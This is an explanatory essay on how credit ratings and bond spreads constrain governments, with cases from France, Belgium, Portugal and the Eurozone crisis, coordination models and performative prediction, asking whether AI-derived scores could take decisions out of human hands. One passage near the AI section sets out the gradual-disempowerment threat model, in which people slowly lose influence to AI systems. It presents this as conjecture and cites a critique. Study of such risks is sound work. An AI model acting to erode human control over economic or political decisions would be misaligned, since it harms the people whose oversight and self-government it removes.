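# How market pressure could remove human discretion once AI-derived scores exist: the lesson of credit ratings and bond spreads

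## What is the argument that scores could take decisions out of human hands?

A credit rating is a rating agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. National governments borrow constantly, and lenders consider their ratings when deciding whether to buy their debt and at what price. Since at least the 1990s, journalists and political scientists have argued over how much power this gives the agencies and the bond market over elected governments. The same question now arises for AI-derived scores, meaning ratings, forecasts or risk estimates that come mainly from a machine-learning system. The worry is that officials would keep the formal right to overrule such a score, but market pressure would prevent them from using it.

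France in late 2026 shows the older form of this pressure, which comes from credit ratings. On 27 November, before parliament had adopted a budget for 2027, S&P Global Ratings kept its rating of French government debt at A+ but changed the outlook, which signals where the rating may move next, from stable to negative. According to Xinhua's *S&P affirms France's sovereign credit rating, revises outlook to negative* (2026), S&P estimated the 2026 deficit at 5.5% of GDP and expected 5.3% in 2027 without further savings. It warned that it could lower the rating if large deficits did not fall meaningfully over the next two years. The finance minister, Roland Lescure, responded that France needed a responsible budget with a deficit of no more than 5%. In Euronews' *France's credit outlook cut to negative by S&P* (2026), he called the decision "a very clear signal that we must have a budget".

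S&P has no vote in the French parliament, but it had attached a forecast and a warning to a budget on which the deputies had yet to vote, and the minister was using them as a reason to pass it. This gave the minister one more argument for a course the government had already chosen. A month earlier, when the agency Fitch turned its own outlook on France negative, the government was already insisting on the "absolute necessity" of a budget by year-end, as Euronews' *France pushes 'responsible' 2027 budget as Fitch cuts debt outlook to 'negative'* (2026) reported. A minister who wanted a larger deficit would have had to argue against S&P's forecast and warning.

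### Bonds, yields and ratings

A government that spends more than it collects borrows the difference, mostly by selling sovereign bonds, which are tradable loans that pay interest and fall due on a fixed date. Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones, known as refinancing, rather than out of taxes, so they have to keep returning to lenders. France plans to borrow a record €340 billion in 2027, according to Journal du Net's *La France va emprunter un montant record de 340 milliards d'euros* (2026). Part of the reason is that bonds from the pandemic years are falling due, according to Boursorama's *La France émettre un montant record d'emprunt en 2027* (2026). Even if France balanced its budget immediately, it would still have to find buyers for new bonds to replace these.

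The yield on a government bond is the annual return to its buyer, which is roughly the interest rate the government pays on new borrowing. The bond's payments are fixed, so the yield rises when investors sell and the price falls. The spread is the gap between that yield and the yield on a safe benchmark, which in the euro area is usually German debt. Traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the French ten-year yield was 5.11% and its spread over Germany was 173.58 basis points, the widest since November 2011, during the Eurozone crisis. The German yield was therefore about 3.37%.

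Some arithmetic gives the scale. If France sold all €340 billion at the ten-year yield, each basis point would cost it €34 million a year, and the whole spread about €5.9 billion a year. (In practice a state borrows for many different periods, and yields will have moved by the time the bonds are sold, so this is only a rough guide.)

The spread reached that level five weeks before S&P acted and about a week before Fitch did. A committee decides a rating, while a spread results from trading between buyers and sellers. The spread also responds to more than government accounts. dpa-AFX's *Haushaltssorgen treiben Risikoaufschlag französischer Anleihen auf 15-Jahreshoch* (2026) attributed the rise partly to violent protests against planned budget savings. If that is right, public resistance to the savings was making French borrowing more expensive.

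The rating scale runs from AAA to D, for default. *Credit Rating Agencies and developing economies*, a policy note that draws on a paper by Stephany Griffith-Jones and Moritz Kraemer for the United Nations, counts 20 steps, or notches. It classes the top ten, down to BBB-, as investment grade and the rest as speculative. France's A+ is the fifth step from the top, five notches above BBB-. Moody's, the third large agency, uses different labels, and its Aa3 for France corresponds to AA-, one notch higher than A+. By the end of November all three agencies had a negative outlook on France, as Cui (2026) reported for Xinhua's Chinese service in *标普下调法国主权信用评级展望至“负面”*. Romania is much closer to speculative grade. In August 2026 it narrowly kept Fitch's lowest investment-grade rating, according to The Straits Times' *Political instability to weigh on Romania's deficit reduction efforts beyond 2026*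 (2026).

S&P, Moody's and Fitch together hold over 90% of the ratings market. All three are profit-making firms based in the United States that earn most of their money from the institutions they rate. The UN note reports profit margins of 60% at Moody's and S&P in 2020. It found no publicised breach since the 2008 financial crisis of the rules separating analysts from sales staff, though it suggests that subtler pressures may favour rich countries. Analysts assess a government's institutions, growth, public finances, external accounts and monetary flexibility. A committee can then raise or lower the result, so people still decide the final rating.

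### From a published score to a changed decision

The popular form of the worry comes from Thomas Friedman, a columnist at the *New York Times*. In February 1996, he said on the American television programme NewsHour that the world had two superpowers, the United States and Moody's. The United States could destroy a country with bombs, he said, and "Moody's can destroy you by downgrading your bonds". He added that it was sometimes unclear which was more powerful.

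It is a good line, but it skips the steps by which an opinion from a private firm could come to govern what a state does. Spelled out, there are five:

1. Someone produces a score and publishes it.
2. Lenders use it when they decide whom to fund and at what price.
3. It enters laws, central bank rules and contracts.
4. Acting against it acquires a price.
5. Decision-makers comply, and in time lose the ability to judge for themselves.

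This argument combines claims from different people, most of whom were writing about credit ratings and had no view on AI.

Rating agencies do publish scores for governments, but the practice became widespread more recently than the agencies' prominence suggests. According to the UN note, few governments had a rating during the Latin American debt crises of the 1980s, and at the start of this century South Africa was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa with one. By January 2020, all three agencies rated the same 70 emerging and developing economies.

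Lenders' reactions to ratings are also well documented, and the agencies mainly dispute how strong they are. *Don't Blame It On Me*, Freeman's profile of the Moody's analyst Vincent Truglia, describes a case from Canada in 1995. Eleven days before the federal budget, Moody's announced that Canada was in imminent danger of losing its top rating. The Canadian dollar tumbled and interest rates soared. The finance minister, Paul Martin, complained that the agency had not waited for the budget, but two months later Moody's lowered the rating by a notch anyway. Truglia said, "People ascribe to us far more importance than we actually have." This one episode cannot settle how much influence Moody's had, because investors could read Canada's accounts for themselves and may already have been nervous.

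Euromoney's *Can anything cut the power of the rating agencies?* notes that the agencies have long defended their ratings as mere opinion. Investors can ignore an opinion until someone writes it into a rule that binds them, a step known as hardwiring. A fund whose rules permit only investment-grade bonds has to sell a government's bonds when the rating drops to BB+, whatever the fund's managers think of that government. According to Euromoney, hardwiring is part of why even the agencies' biggest critics struggle to see how markets could do without them.

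The political scientists Zsófia Barta and Kristin Makszin give the clearest statement of the idea that a score puts a price on policy. *The strings of the 'golden straightjacket'*, a summary of their research for Cambridge University Press, describes an analysis of 635 S&P reports on 40 European countries from 1999 to 2012. Politics and policy made up over a third of the reports' substantive content. S&P also warned how future political developments might affect the rating, which Barta and Makszin call putting a "price tag" on the alternatives. Because the analysis counted terms, it shows what S&P chose to write about but not how many basis points a given policy cost. Barta and Makszin contrast their findings with those of Layna Mosley, who interviewed investors and concluded that, in developed countries, they watch only headline figures such as inflation and the deficit, and otherwise leave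 governments "room to move".

Occasionally someone estimates what a downgrade would cost. According to Freeman, Quebec's government estimated that a downgrade by Moody's in 1995 would add $26 million a year to its interest costs. Agencies also announce what could earn a better rating. In October 2026, while Belgium's governing parties were negotiating more than €10 billion of budget cuts, S&P told the country what might lower its rating and what might raise it. The Brussels Times' *S&P warns Belgium on credit rating downgrade* (2026) reported that lasting reductions in the deficit and a smaller debt could bring an upgrade.

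It is less certain that governments then comply. In France the government's spokeswoman, Maud Bregeon, said in August 2026 that rising borrowing costs would require "serious" budget talks in parliament, according to Reuters' *French parliament will need 'serious' budget talks given bond market tensions* (2026). In Belgium the Flemish socialists, one of the governing parties, rejected proposed cuts the week before S&P's warning. Even when a government complies, the decision may still be in human hands, because people can use a score to press their side of a domestic dispute. Truglia told Freeman that Canadians in the private sector were phoning Moody's to ask for a downgrade because they wanted to force their government to cut the deficit.

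Friedman's writing can be read that way. In a column that Barta and Makszin quote, he wrote that Moody's and the bond market were imposing on democracies decisions that they, "left to their own devices, simply cannot take". A reader who thinks governments borrow too much could accept that claim and be relieved.

### The right to decide and the means to decide

Discretion is the ability of a person or an elected body to choose something other than what a score recommends or rewards. It has a legal form, the right to decide, and a practical form, the ability to bear the consequences of the decision. Credit ratings don't affect the French parliament's legal right to reject every saving that Lescure proposes. The argument about scores concerns practical discretion, which is a matter of degree.

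Suppose, for illustration, that rejecting the savings added 50 basis points to the yield on all €340 billion of next year's borrowing. The extra interest would be €1.7 billion a year. Bonds sold earlier would keep their old rates, so the extra interest would start small and grow as the government refinanced more of its debt. A government might well decide that its programme was worth that much. But if lenders stopped buying its bonds altogether, it could not go ahead at any price. Both the extra interest and the lost funding are part of the cost of deviation, but only the lost funding comes close to taking the decision out of the government's hands.

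A government that runs a larger deficit will usually pay more to borrow whether or not anyone scores it, because lenders can see the debt. Only the extra cost that the score itself adds counts towards the argument. Truglia in effect argued that this extra cost is small, since a rating "is just a measure of risk". Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999), whose study the UN note summarises, concluded the opposite about the East Asian crisis of the late 1990s. They found that the agencies failed to predict the crisis, then cut ratings further than economic conditions warranted, which raised the cost of borrowing for countries already in trouble. A score can be self-fulfilling in this way, by helping to cause the outcome it predicts. According to the note, most studies support the broader claim that ratings amplify booms and busts, although a few do not.

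The consequences of deviating also depend on who deviates. When S&P took away the United States' AAA rating in August 2011, the government replied that the agency's estimate contained a $2 trillion error, and there was little effect on the American economy, according to Dawn's *Credit rating variation*. Two years later the US Department of Justice sued S&P on grounds other than its sovereign ratings. S&P called the suit "retaliation". It settled in 2015 for $1.5 billion, more than a year's profits, and few governments could force a rating agency to pay so much.

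### Where the record ends and conjecture about AI begins

For credit ratings, the first three links have already happened. The fourth has too, though its size is disputed, and there are examples of both compliance and refusal. The loss of the ability to judge is conjecture even for ratings. Decades of ratings have not stopped the American and French governments from doing their own calculations. The American reply of 2011 required officials who could check S&P's figures and challenge them, and France's finance minister still names a deficit ceiling different from S&P's forecast.

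With AI, the first link already exists in places. Economists at the University of Cambridge used AI to forecast how climate change would affect sovereign ratings, and the UN note cites their estimate that 63 countries would lose more than one notch by 2030 if emissions continued at current levels. Such a forecast would constrain a finance minister only if lenders set prices by it, or if regulators and fund managers wrote it into their rules. The claim that AI-derived scores will come to bind governments in this way is a conjecture, based on an analogy with credit ratings.

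The final step, in which people stop being able to judge for themselves, is part of a wider hypothesis called gradual disempowerment. It holds that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in each, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* and present it as a risk that could grow out of existing trends and incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument from bond markets doesn't depend on part of that assumption, because ratings constrained governments long before machines could write them. It does depend on lenders trusting the new scores enough to act on them.

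## How does a published score change what a government pays to borrow?

Lenders may act on a score because they learn something from it, because a rule requires them to, or because they expect other lenders to act on it. Only the first reason depends on lenders believing the score. A rule applies whether or not they believe it, and lenders who privately doubt a score may still act on it if each expects the others to.

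### What lenders learn

Suppose lenders think a government has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They need about half a percentage point of extra yield to break even. An agency then publishes a rating that implies a 2% chance. Lenders who believe the rating now need a full percentage point, so they sell the government's bonds until the price falls far enough to provide it. The government then pays about half a percentage point more on its next bond.

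This only works if the rating contains something the lenders didn't know. There is good evidence that company ratings can. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) describes a natural experiment that Kliger and Sarig studied. In April 1982 Moody's began adding numbers to its letter grades, so a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. The change came from Moody's and not from the companies, yet their bond yields moved in the direction the new numbers implied.

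A government probably keeps less information private than a company does, since it publishes its budget and much of the data that analysts use. The agencies may even be learning from the market. *Sovereign Ratings* (2018), a working paper from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, tested 29 variables that might explain the judgement of one agency's rating committee. Government bond yields were among the best predictors, along with growth, the trend in debt and the burden of interest payments. If committees look at yields before they decide, some of the apparent effect of ratings on yields is an effect of yields on ratings.

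Lenders can also learn about politics from scores. The International Country Risk Guide is a commercial rating that scores political risk on a 100-point scale. *The growing impact of political risk on financial markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports an estimate that government bond yields are on average 106 basis points higher when a country's score is 10 points worse. But Bruegel also compared six political-risk scores and found little agreement among them. The agreement statistic was at most 0.25, and the usual threshold for acceptable agreement is 0.667. An investor who distrusts one score can easily find another, unless a regulation or contract specifies whose score counts.

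### Rules that tie lenders to a rating

Bank capital rules are one way a credit rating affects what a government pays to borrow. Under the standardised approach in the Basel accords, the international standards for banks, a bank needs no capital against government bonds rated AA- or better. The risk weight is 20% for bonds in the A range, 50% in the BBB range and 100% from BB+ down to B-. With a basic requirement of 8% of the weighted amount, a bank holding €100 million of bonds would need €1.6 million of capital if they were rated A+, €4 million at BBB+ and €8 million at BB+. Capital is shareholders' money and costs more than deposits, so a bank wants a higher yield on lower-rated bonds. However, regulators may set lower weights for debt in a country's own currency, and the European Union sets the weight at zero for such debt issued by its members. A downgrade of France therefore does not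 raise the capital a French bank needs to hold French government bonds in euros.

Investment rules are more abrupt because they often exclude a bond altogether. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot and Milbourn, 2002) notes that American regulations have barred various financial institutions from holding speculative-grade bonds since as early as 1936, and that pension funds often set similar limits in their own guidelines. Private contracts can also be tied to ratings. In a 2002 Moody's survey cited by Manso, 87.5% of companies said their financial contracts included a rating trigger, a clause that takes effect when the rating changes.

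Rules like these produce what UN DESA (2023), the United Nations' economic department, calls "cliff effects". A downgrade from BBB to BBB- may change little, but the next one, to BB+, removes a whole group of buyers at once, even if the government's finances worsened by the same amount each time.

Two studies show the effect of a rule when the rating itself doesn't change. Manso summarises one, by Kisgen and Strahan, of what happened after American regulators certified Dominion Bond Rating Service, a small Canadian agency now called DBRS, so that its ratings counted for regulatory purposes. Yields fell for companies that Dominion rated higher than the already certified agencies did. The other study used a 2005 change to the rules of the Lehman Brothers bond indices, which moved some bonds from high yield to investment grade. Their prices rose by more than the market would explain. Both studies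 concern companies, but they isolate the effect of a rule better than anything available for governments.

### Portugal and DBRS

The clearest case for a government involves the same small agency, DBRS. The European Central Bank (ECB) lends to banks against collateral, assets that the bank pledges, and it ordinarily requires a rating of at least BBB-. From 2015 it also bought government bonds on a large scale, and a country needed an investment-grade rating from only one of four agencies to qualify. Three of them had cut Portugal to speculative grade, but according to ECO News' *Portugal keeps access to EU financial help* (2016), DBRS had not, even after the €78 billion bailout of 2011.

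DBRS did not have this influence throughout the crisis. *Continued eligibility as collateral of marketable debt instruments* (2011), an article of an ECB decision, suspended the ECB's rating threshold for Portuguese government debt. While that waiver applied, a downgrade by DBRS would not have made the bonds ineligible as collateral. By 2016 the ordinary threshold applied again, and Portugal's access to the purchases depended on DBRS's rating of BBB (low), the equivalent of BBB-.

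DBRS's review of Portugal's rating on 21 October 2016 became a national event. A month earlier, *Portugal on the brink* (Mayer and Gehringer, 2016) had warned that a downgrade would probably mean a new rescue programme, and that Portuguese banks could then no longer regularly use their government's bonds to borrow from the ECB. *Rating review puts Portugal on edge* (Euromoney) reported that speculation about a downgrade was making the bonds more volatile. The day before the review, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, confirmed that a downgrade would take Portugal out of the bank's bond purchase programme. On the day of the review, yields fell towards a six-week low because the prime minister, António Costa, had said he had no doubt that DBRS would keep the rating. *Portugal's bond yields near six-week low* (Business Recorder, 2016) explained that analysts took this as a strong hint, since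 agencies must tell a government the result a day in advance.

DBRS kept the rating and its stable outlook. It cited Portugal's euro membership and adherence to the European Union's economic rules, according to Bloomberg's *Portugal Keeps Credit Rating That Ensures Eligibility for QE* (2016). DBRS also warned in its rating statement that "policy reversals" could endanger the labour-market reforms of the bailout years. Yields fell again the following Monday, as ECO News' *Interests reach new minimum after DBRS maintains Portugal’s rating* (2016) reported.

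Lenders learned from the unchanged rating that the ECB could keep buying Portuguese bonds, but they learned little about Portugal's finances, so the fall in yields looks like an effect of the rule. A few days of trading is thin evidence, and other news may have helped. In December, ECO News' *Portugal will face DBRS’s first credit rating’ review on April 21, 2017* said that Portugal was paying 3.7% and would have paid over 5% without the ECB. If that is right, more than 130 basis points depended on the opinion of the smallest of the four agencies. That dependence ended in September 2017, when S&P raised Portugal to investment grade.

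The ECB wrote this rule and could change it, a choice Portugal's government did not have in 2016. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the ECB decided to keep accepting as collateral assets that met the BBB- requirement on 7 April, even if agencies later cut them as far as BB. It wanted to avoid "procyclical dynamics", in which downgrades during a slump make the slump worse.

### When lenders depend on each other

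Coordination is harder to see than a rule, so here is an example with numbers. Suppose a government has to refinance 100 this year, and lenders need to get back 102 on average a year later. There is a 0.8 probability that next year will be good and the government can repay up to 120, and a 0.2 probability that it will be bad and the government can repay only 105. If the government owes more than it can repay, it defaults and the lenders recover 50.

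Lenders who expect repayment in both good and bad years ask for 102. The government can afford that even in a bad year, so it always pays. Lenders who expect a default in a bad year ask for 115 to make up for the loss, because 0.8 × 115 + 0.2 × 50 = 102. The government can pay 115 in a good year but not in a bad one, so it defaults in a bad year, as they expected.

The economy and the government are the same in these outcomes. A published default probability of 0% would be correct if lenders believed it, and so would one of 20%. A single small lender can't escape the bad outcome by asking for less. If it asked for 102 while everyone else asked for 115, the government would still default in a bad year, and that lender would get back 91.6 on average.

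*Servicing the Public Debt* (Calvo, 1988) made the original argument that government debt can have several self-consistent outcomes. *Self-fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* (Ayres, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) uses a model much like the example to show that this depends on how much the government owes. Suppose lenders in the example always recover half of what they lent. If the government has to refinance less than about 91, it faces only the low rate, because it could pay even what pessimistic lenders ask. Between 91 and 103, either rate is possible. Between 103 and about 104, only the high rate is possible, because the government would default in a bad year even if lenders were optimistic. Above about 104, no interest rate would give lenders the return they need. A high yield can therefore come from pessimism or from real weakness, and it is impossible to tell which from the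 yield alone.

Ayres and colleagues fitted a larger version of the model to Argentina and Spain and found that expectations could trigger a crisis only during long stagnations. Even so, when they made the lenders to their simulated Argentina optimistic, it went from defaulting repeatedly to hardly ever defaulting. The real Argentina paid an average spread of 7 percentage points between 1993 and 1999 on debt of only about 35% of GDP. The extra interest came to almost 2.5% of GDP a year, or 15% over the period. Ayres and colleagues ask whether Argentina would have defaulted in 2002 if it had faced lower rates.

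One reason for caution about the theory is that it needs an economy with distinct good and bad times. With the smoother distributions that economists commonly assume, the interest rate in Calvo's bad outcome oddly falls as the government borrows more. Economists also disagree about how often the mechanism operates. Bocola and Dovis, whom Ayres and colleagues cite, concluded from a related model that expectations played only a minor role in the European debt crisis.

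### How the threat of a bad score can demand austerity

The government in the example can rule out the bad outcome if it convinces lenders that it would cut spending or raise taxes to find 115 in a bad year, rather than 105. Lenders who ask for 115 would then get it every year. That is more than they need, so they would compete and the price would fall back to 102. A score of 20% would no longer be correct, even if everyone believed it. The government could also rule out the bad outcome by repaying 9 of the 100 before refinancing the rest. Both remedies are austerity, meaning spending cuts and tax rises that reduce the government's deficit.

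In the end the government pays 102, which it could have afforded all along. It needed the extra capacity of 10 only to reassure lenders, though it may have had to pass real cuts to do so. Ayres and colleagues call this response "endogenous austerity". In their simulation of Spain, the threat of high spreads was enough to make the government hold back its borrowing, and the high spreads never appeared. This makes the power of markets hard to measure from spreads, because a low spread may mean either that lenders put no pressure on a government or that the government has already given way.

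Something similar seems to have happened with ratings. UN DESA reports that fear of downgrades discouraged some developing countries from joining official debt relief, including the G20's suspension of debt payments.

Besides austerity, another remedy is possible: a lender with ample funds could promise to buy the bonds at 104. The government would then never owe more than it can repay, other lenders would have no reason to ask for 115, and the large lender might not have to buy anything. Foco Económico's *Self-fullfilling Profecies in Sovereign Debt Markets* interprets the ECB's 2012 bond-buying announcement this way. Calvo proposed a ceiling on interest rates. In the example, any ceiling from 102 to 105 would work as long as lenders did not withdraw altogether.

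### Why lenders would coordinate on a rating

Calvo's argument does not require a rating agency. Lenders' expectations could settle on anything that all lenders see and know the others see. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006), in the published version of the paper on coordination, argue that credit ratings suit this role well and call them a "focal point". They argue this because of hardwiring, since everyone knows that some investors have to follow the rating.

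In the 2002 version, Boot and Milbourn consider a company that can choose between a safe project and a risky one. Lenders who expect the risky project charge more, which makes the risky project the better choice for the company. Boot and Milbourn prove that once a large enough share of lenders is sure to expect the safe project, the company chooses it, and the remaining lenders do best to expect it too.

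The same reasoning gives a threshold in the government example. Suppose the rating is good, and the lenders who follow it ask for 102 while the rest ask for 115. The government can still repay in a bad year if the average is no more than 105, so at least 77% of the lending has to follow the rating. If the rating is bad, the followers ask for 115 and the rest ask for 102. The average passes 105 once slightly more than 23% of the lending follows the rating. After that, the lenders who asked for 102 are losing money and have to ask for more. For a government this close to its limit, the share of lending that has to follow a bad rating to prevent repayment in a bad year is much smaller than the share that has to follow a good rating to make repayment possible. If the government could repay 110 in a bad year, about 62% of the lending would have to follow the bad rating to prevent repayment.

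Boot and colleagues also explain why agencies announce possible downgrades in advance. While a company is on watch, its managers can promise specific steps to protect the rating, and the agency can wait to see whether they follow through. Boot and colleagues call this an implicit contract. The conditions that S&P set out for Belgium in October 2026 look much like such a contract, except that S&P was dealing with a coalition accountable to voters rather than with company managers.

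In Manso's model, an agency that wants only to predict default correctly can still affect whether a company defaults, because the company's interest payments rise when its rating falls. If the agency is "soft" and gives a high rating, the company pays less interest and is less likely to default, which justifies the rating. A "tough" agency's low rating is also justified, because the higher interest payments make default more likely. In Manso's main numerical example, losses from bankruptcy were about 10% of the value of the company's assets with the tough agency and close to zero with the soft one. When several outcomes are possible, a small piece of bad news can also lead to a downgrade of several notches or to immediate default, even though the agency is accurate throughout.

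When several agencies rate a borrower, the result depends on whose rating counts. In Manso's model, only the outcome with the fewest defaults remains possible if interest payments follow the best available rating, and only the outcome with the most defaults if they follow the worst. The ECB's rule in 2016 was lenient because it required only one investment-grade rating. If it had required one from all four agencies, Portugal would already have been excluded.

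In practice, it's difficult to tell whether lenders follow a rating because they believe it or because they expect others to follow it. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2025), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, separated these motives in a laboratory experiment. Participants played in groups of five, and each decided whether to buy a company's bond after receiving an imprecise private signal about its finances. In one version they also saw a public rating. Participants also estimated the company's finances and how many others would buy. A good rating led more people to buy and a bad one led fewer to, mainly by changing how many others they expected to buy. The stakes in such games are modest, and a group of five is very different from a bond market, but the mechanism was the one Boot and colleagues had proposed.

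### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same feedback in a more general form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's opening example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which increases the risk.

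They define a stable point for such a system. Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions. The model with settings θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimises the average prediction error over all θ, measured on outcomes drawn from D(θ*).

In other words, once everyone has reacted to the model, no other model would have predicted the resulting outcomes better. Retraining it on the new data would produce the same model. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish this from a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is tested on the outcomes it produces.

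In the government example, 0% and 20% are stable points. Suppose that lenders take whatever probability a forecaster publishes at face value and set their price by it:

| Published chance of default | Lenders ask for | Government defaults | Actual chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | never | 0% |
| 5% | 104.7 | never | 0% |
| 10% | 107.8 | in a bad year | 20% |
| 20% | 115 | in a bad year | 20% |
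| 30% | 124.3 | in any year | 100% |

The outcome changes when the published chance of default passes about 5.5%. A forecaster who first publishes 5% for many governments of this kind sees none default and revises the score to 0%, while one who first publishes 6% sees a fifth of them default and revises it to 20%. Both revised scores then match the default rates that follow, and neither forecaster can tell from the data that a different first score would have led to a different default rate. Above roughly 26%, the government could not pay even in a good year. Lenders who understood this would refuse to lend, which would also cause a default.

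Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the way it measures error meets some technical conditions. The example doesn't meet the first condition because of the jump at 5.5%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a wide class of algorithms that learn continuously from new data also converges to performative stability.

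Stability doesn't make a score good for anyone, however. The usual measure of accuracy is the squared prediction error, which averages zero for the 0% score in the example and 0.16 for the 20% score. A forecaster interested only in accuracy should therefore prefer the outcome without defaults. But a score of 100% that scared away every lender, and so caused a default, would also have an error of zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, distinguish between improving a forecast by learning about the world and improving it by steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the related point that predictions can shape outcomes and still pass demanding tests of accuracy, which leaves open whether they are worth having.

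Some predictions instead prevent what they predict, a case that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats as part of the same subject. If an agency publishes a 20% chance of default and the government responds with enough austerity to make default impossible, the forecast turns out wrong because the government acted on it. A record of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that an agency has no influence.

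### What a notch costs

None of these models shows how many basis points a rating is worth. *Sovereign Ratings and Risk Pricing, Agency Divergences in the European Union* (Afonso, Alves and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent estimate. It converts the ratings that S&P, Moody's and Fitch gave the 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2024 to a scale from 0 to 21. It then estimates a "shadow rating", which is the rating each country would have if ratings depended only on eight measures, including inflation, public debt, unemployment and government revenue. An agency's deviation is its actual rating minus the shadow rating, so it is positive when the agency rates a country higher than the measures imply.

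Next they compared both parts with yearly average spreads over Germany for 19 euro-area countries from 1999 to 2024, allowing for permanent differences between countries and for shocks common to all of them in a given year. A shadow rating one notch better went with a spread about 51 basis points lower, and a deviation one notch better went with a spread about 52 basis points lower. Both figures are about half the sample's average spread of about 104 basis points. Harsh deviations went with a larger difference in spread than generous ones, at 64 basis points per notch against 43. The difference was also larger for countries that owed more than 100% of GDP, at 64 basis points per notch rather than 44.

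The deviation includes everything that the eight measures miss, and lenders may see the same things as the agencies. Markets may therefore not charge as much for the agencies' opinions as for the facts, even though the estimates suggest that they do. When Afonso and colleagues added economic data from the previous year, the estimate for the deviation fell to 31 basis points. They describe their results as associations and accept that yearly data cannot separate the effect of a rating from investors' anticipation of it, or from news that moves ratings and yields together. The regressions also cannot separate information, rules and coordination from each other.

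The split itself has another problem. Afonso and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict ratings from the same eight measures, and the best fitted almost perfectly, leaving hardly anything for agency judgement to explain. They take this as support for their simpler model, and treat the gap between its predictions and the actual ratings as true agency judgement. The opposite conclusion seems more natural. If eight public measures explain ratings that well, then most of the gap comes from the simpler model's failure to capture how the measures combine. If the machine-learning models fit so well only because they overfitted the sample, they can't support the simpler one. The estimate of 52 basis points for agency opinion is therefore much less secure than the overall association of about 52 basis points per notch of the actual rating.

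Suppose, though, that a one-notch downgrade does add 50 basis points to a government's borrowing rate. A government with debt of 100% of GDP that refinances an eighth of it each year would pay the higher rate on 12.5% of GDP in the first year. The extra cost would be about 0.06% of GDP that year and would grow by the same amount each year as older bonds fall due, reaching 0.5% of GDP in the eighth year (assuming that the debt ratio and the extra yield stay the same). The total over the eight years would be 2.25% of GDP.

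A rise of 130 basis points, the amount ECO News attributed to the ECB's support, would cost the same government 0.16% of GDP in the first year and 1.3% a year by the eighth. If lenders stopped buying its debt, it would have to repay the 12.5% of GDP that falls due in the first year without new borrowing.

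## What did bond markets and ratings do to governments in the Eurozone crisis?

Lenders stopped financing Greece in the spring of 2010, six months after it told the European Union that its deficit would be more than three times the planned figure. Within about a year Ireland and Portugal needed rescue loans too, and in November 2011 the prime ministers of Greece and Italy both left office. Bondholders were not the only ones putting pressure on these governments, and separating their influence from the rest takes some care. Even so, people often have these events in mind when they say that markets can overrule elected governments.

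### From a revised deficit to two new governments

On 21 October 2009 Greece raised its reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP, and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributed the new forecast to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. It also found that the Greek statistical office was not independent of the finance ministry. In November 2010 the EU's statisticians put the 2009 deficit higher still, at 15.4%, as investingLive reported.

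The economist Gunther Tichy traced the agencies' response in a journal forum, *Credit Rating Agencies* (Lannoo, Tichy and colleagues, 2011). Fitch cut Greece to A- the day after the revision, and by the end of 2009 both Fitch and S&P had it at BBB+. Moody's was slower, and on 2 December it published a report titled "Investor Fears of Liquidity Crisis in Greece are Overdone". On 27 April 2010 S&P was the first of the three to cut Greece to speculative grade, and Moody's followed in June with a four-notch cut. The Greek spread, which Tichy measures against the euro-area average rather than Germany, averaged 1.4 percentage points in 2009 and reached 2.7 in March 2010 and 4.3 in April. That spring the other euro-area governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend Greece €110 billion, on condition that it carried out cuts and reforms.

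The loans did not bring private lenders back. The Greek spread rose to about 8 percentage points in the second half of 2010. Ireland's spread rose from 2.0 points in June to 4.7 in November, and the three agencies downgraded Ireland four times between July and October. Ireland received its rescue on 22 November. S&P downgraded Portugal in March 2011, and Portugal received its rescue on 16 May.

In the autumn of 2011 the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, called a referendum on a new rescue deal. On 2 November the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, summoned him to Cannes. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2011), they said the vote would really be about whether Greece kept the euro, and Greece would not get its next €8 billion until after it. "We would prefer to accomplish this with Greece, rather than without Greece," Merkel said, as DW reported.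 Papandreou's finance minister then led a revolt against the referendum. The opposition leader, Antonis Samaras, called for a temporary government to ratify the loan deal and hold elections, according to DW's *Athens unraveling*. Papandreou dropped the referendum and then resigned. The Press Project, relaying an account in the *Financial Times*, reports that the president of the European Commission and his staff had suggested before the Cannes meeting that Lucas Papademos head a unity government. Papademos became prime minister in November.

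Italy had no rescue loans that lenders could withhold. Its prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, lost his majority in a budget vote on 8 November 2011 and agreed to step down. The next day the yield on Italy's ten-year bonds passed 7% for the first time since the launch of the euro and closed at 7.25%, according to CNNMoney's *Italian bonds flashing warning signs* (2011). PBS's *Italy's debt rate hits record 7% despite Berlusconi resignation announcement* put government debt at 118% of GDP. Berlusconi resigned that Saturday, and on Monday the economist Mario Monti began consultations to form a government of experts. Global Voices' *Italy* (2011) reports that most of the country's political and financial leaders backed Monti. Italian deputies brought Berlusconi down, but they did so as the country's borrowing costs were rising towards a level that few thought it could pay for long.

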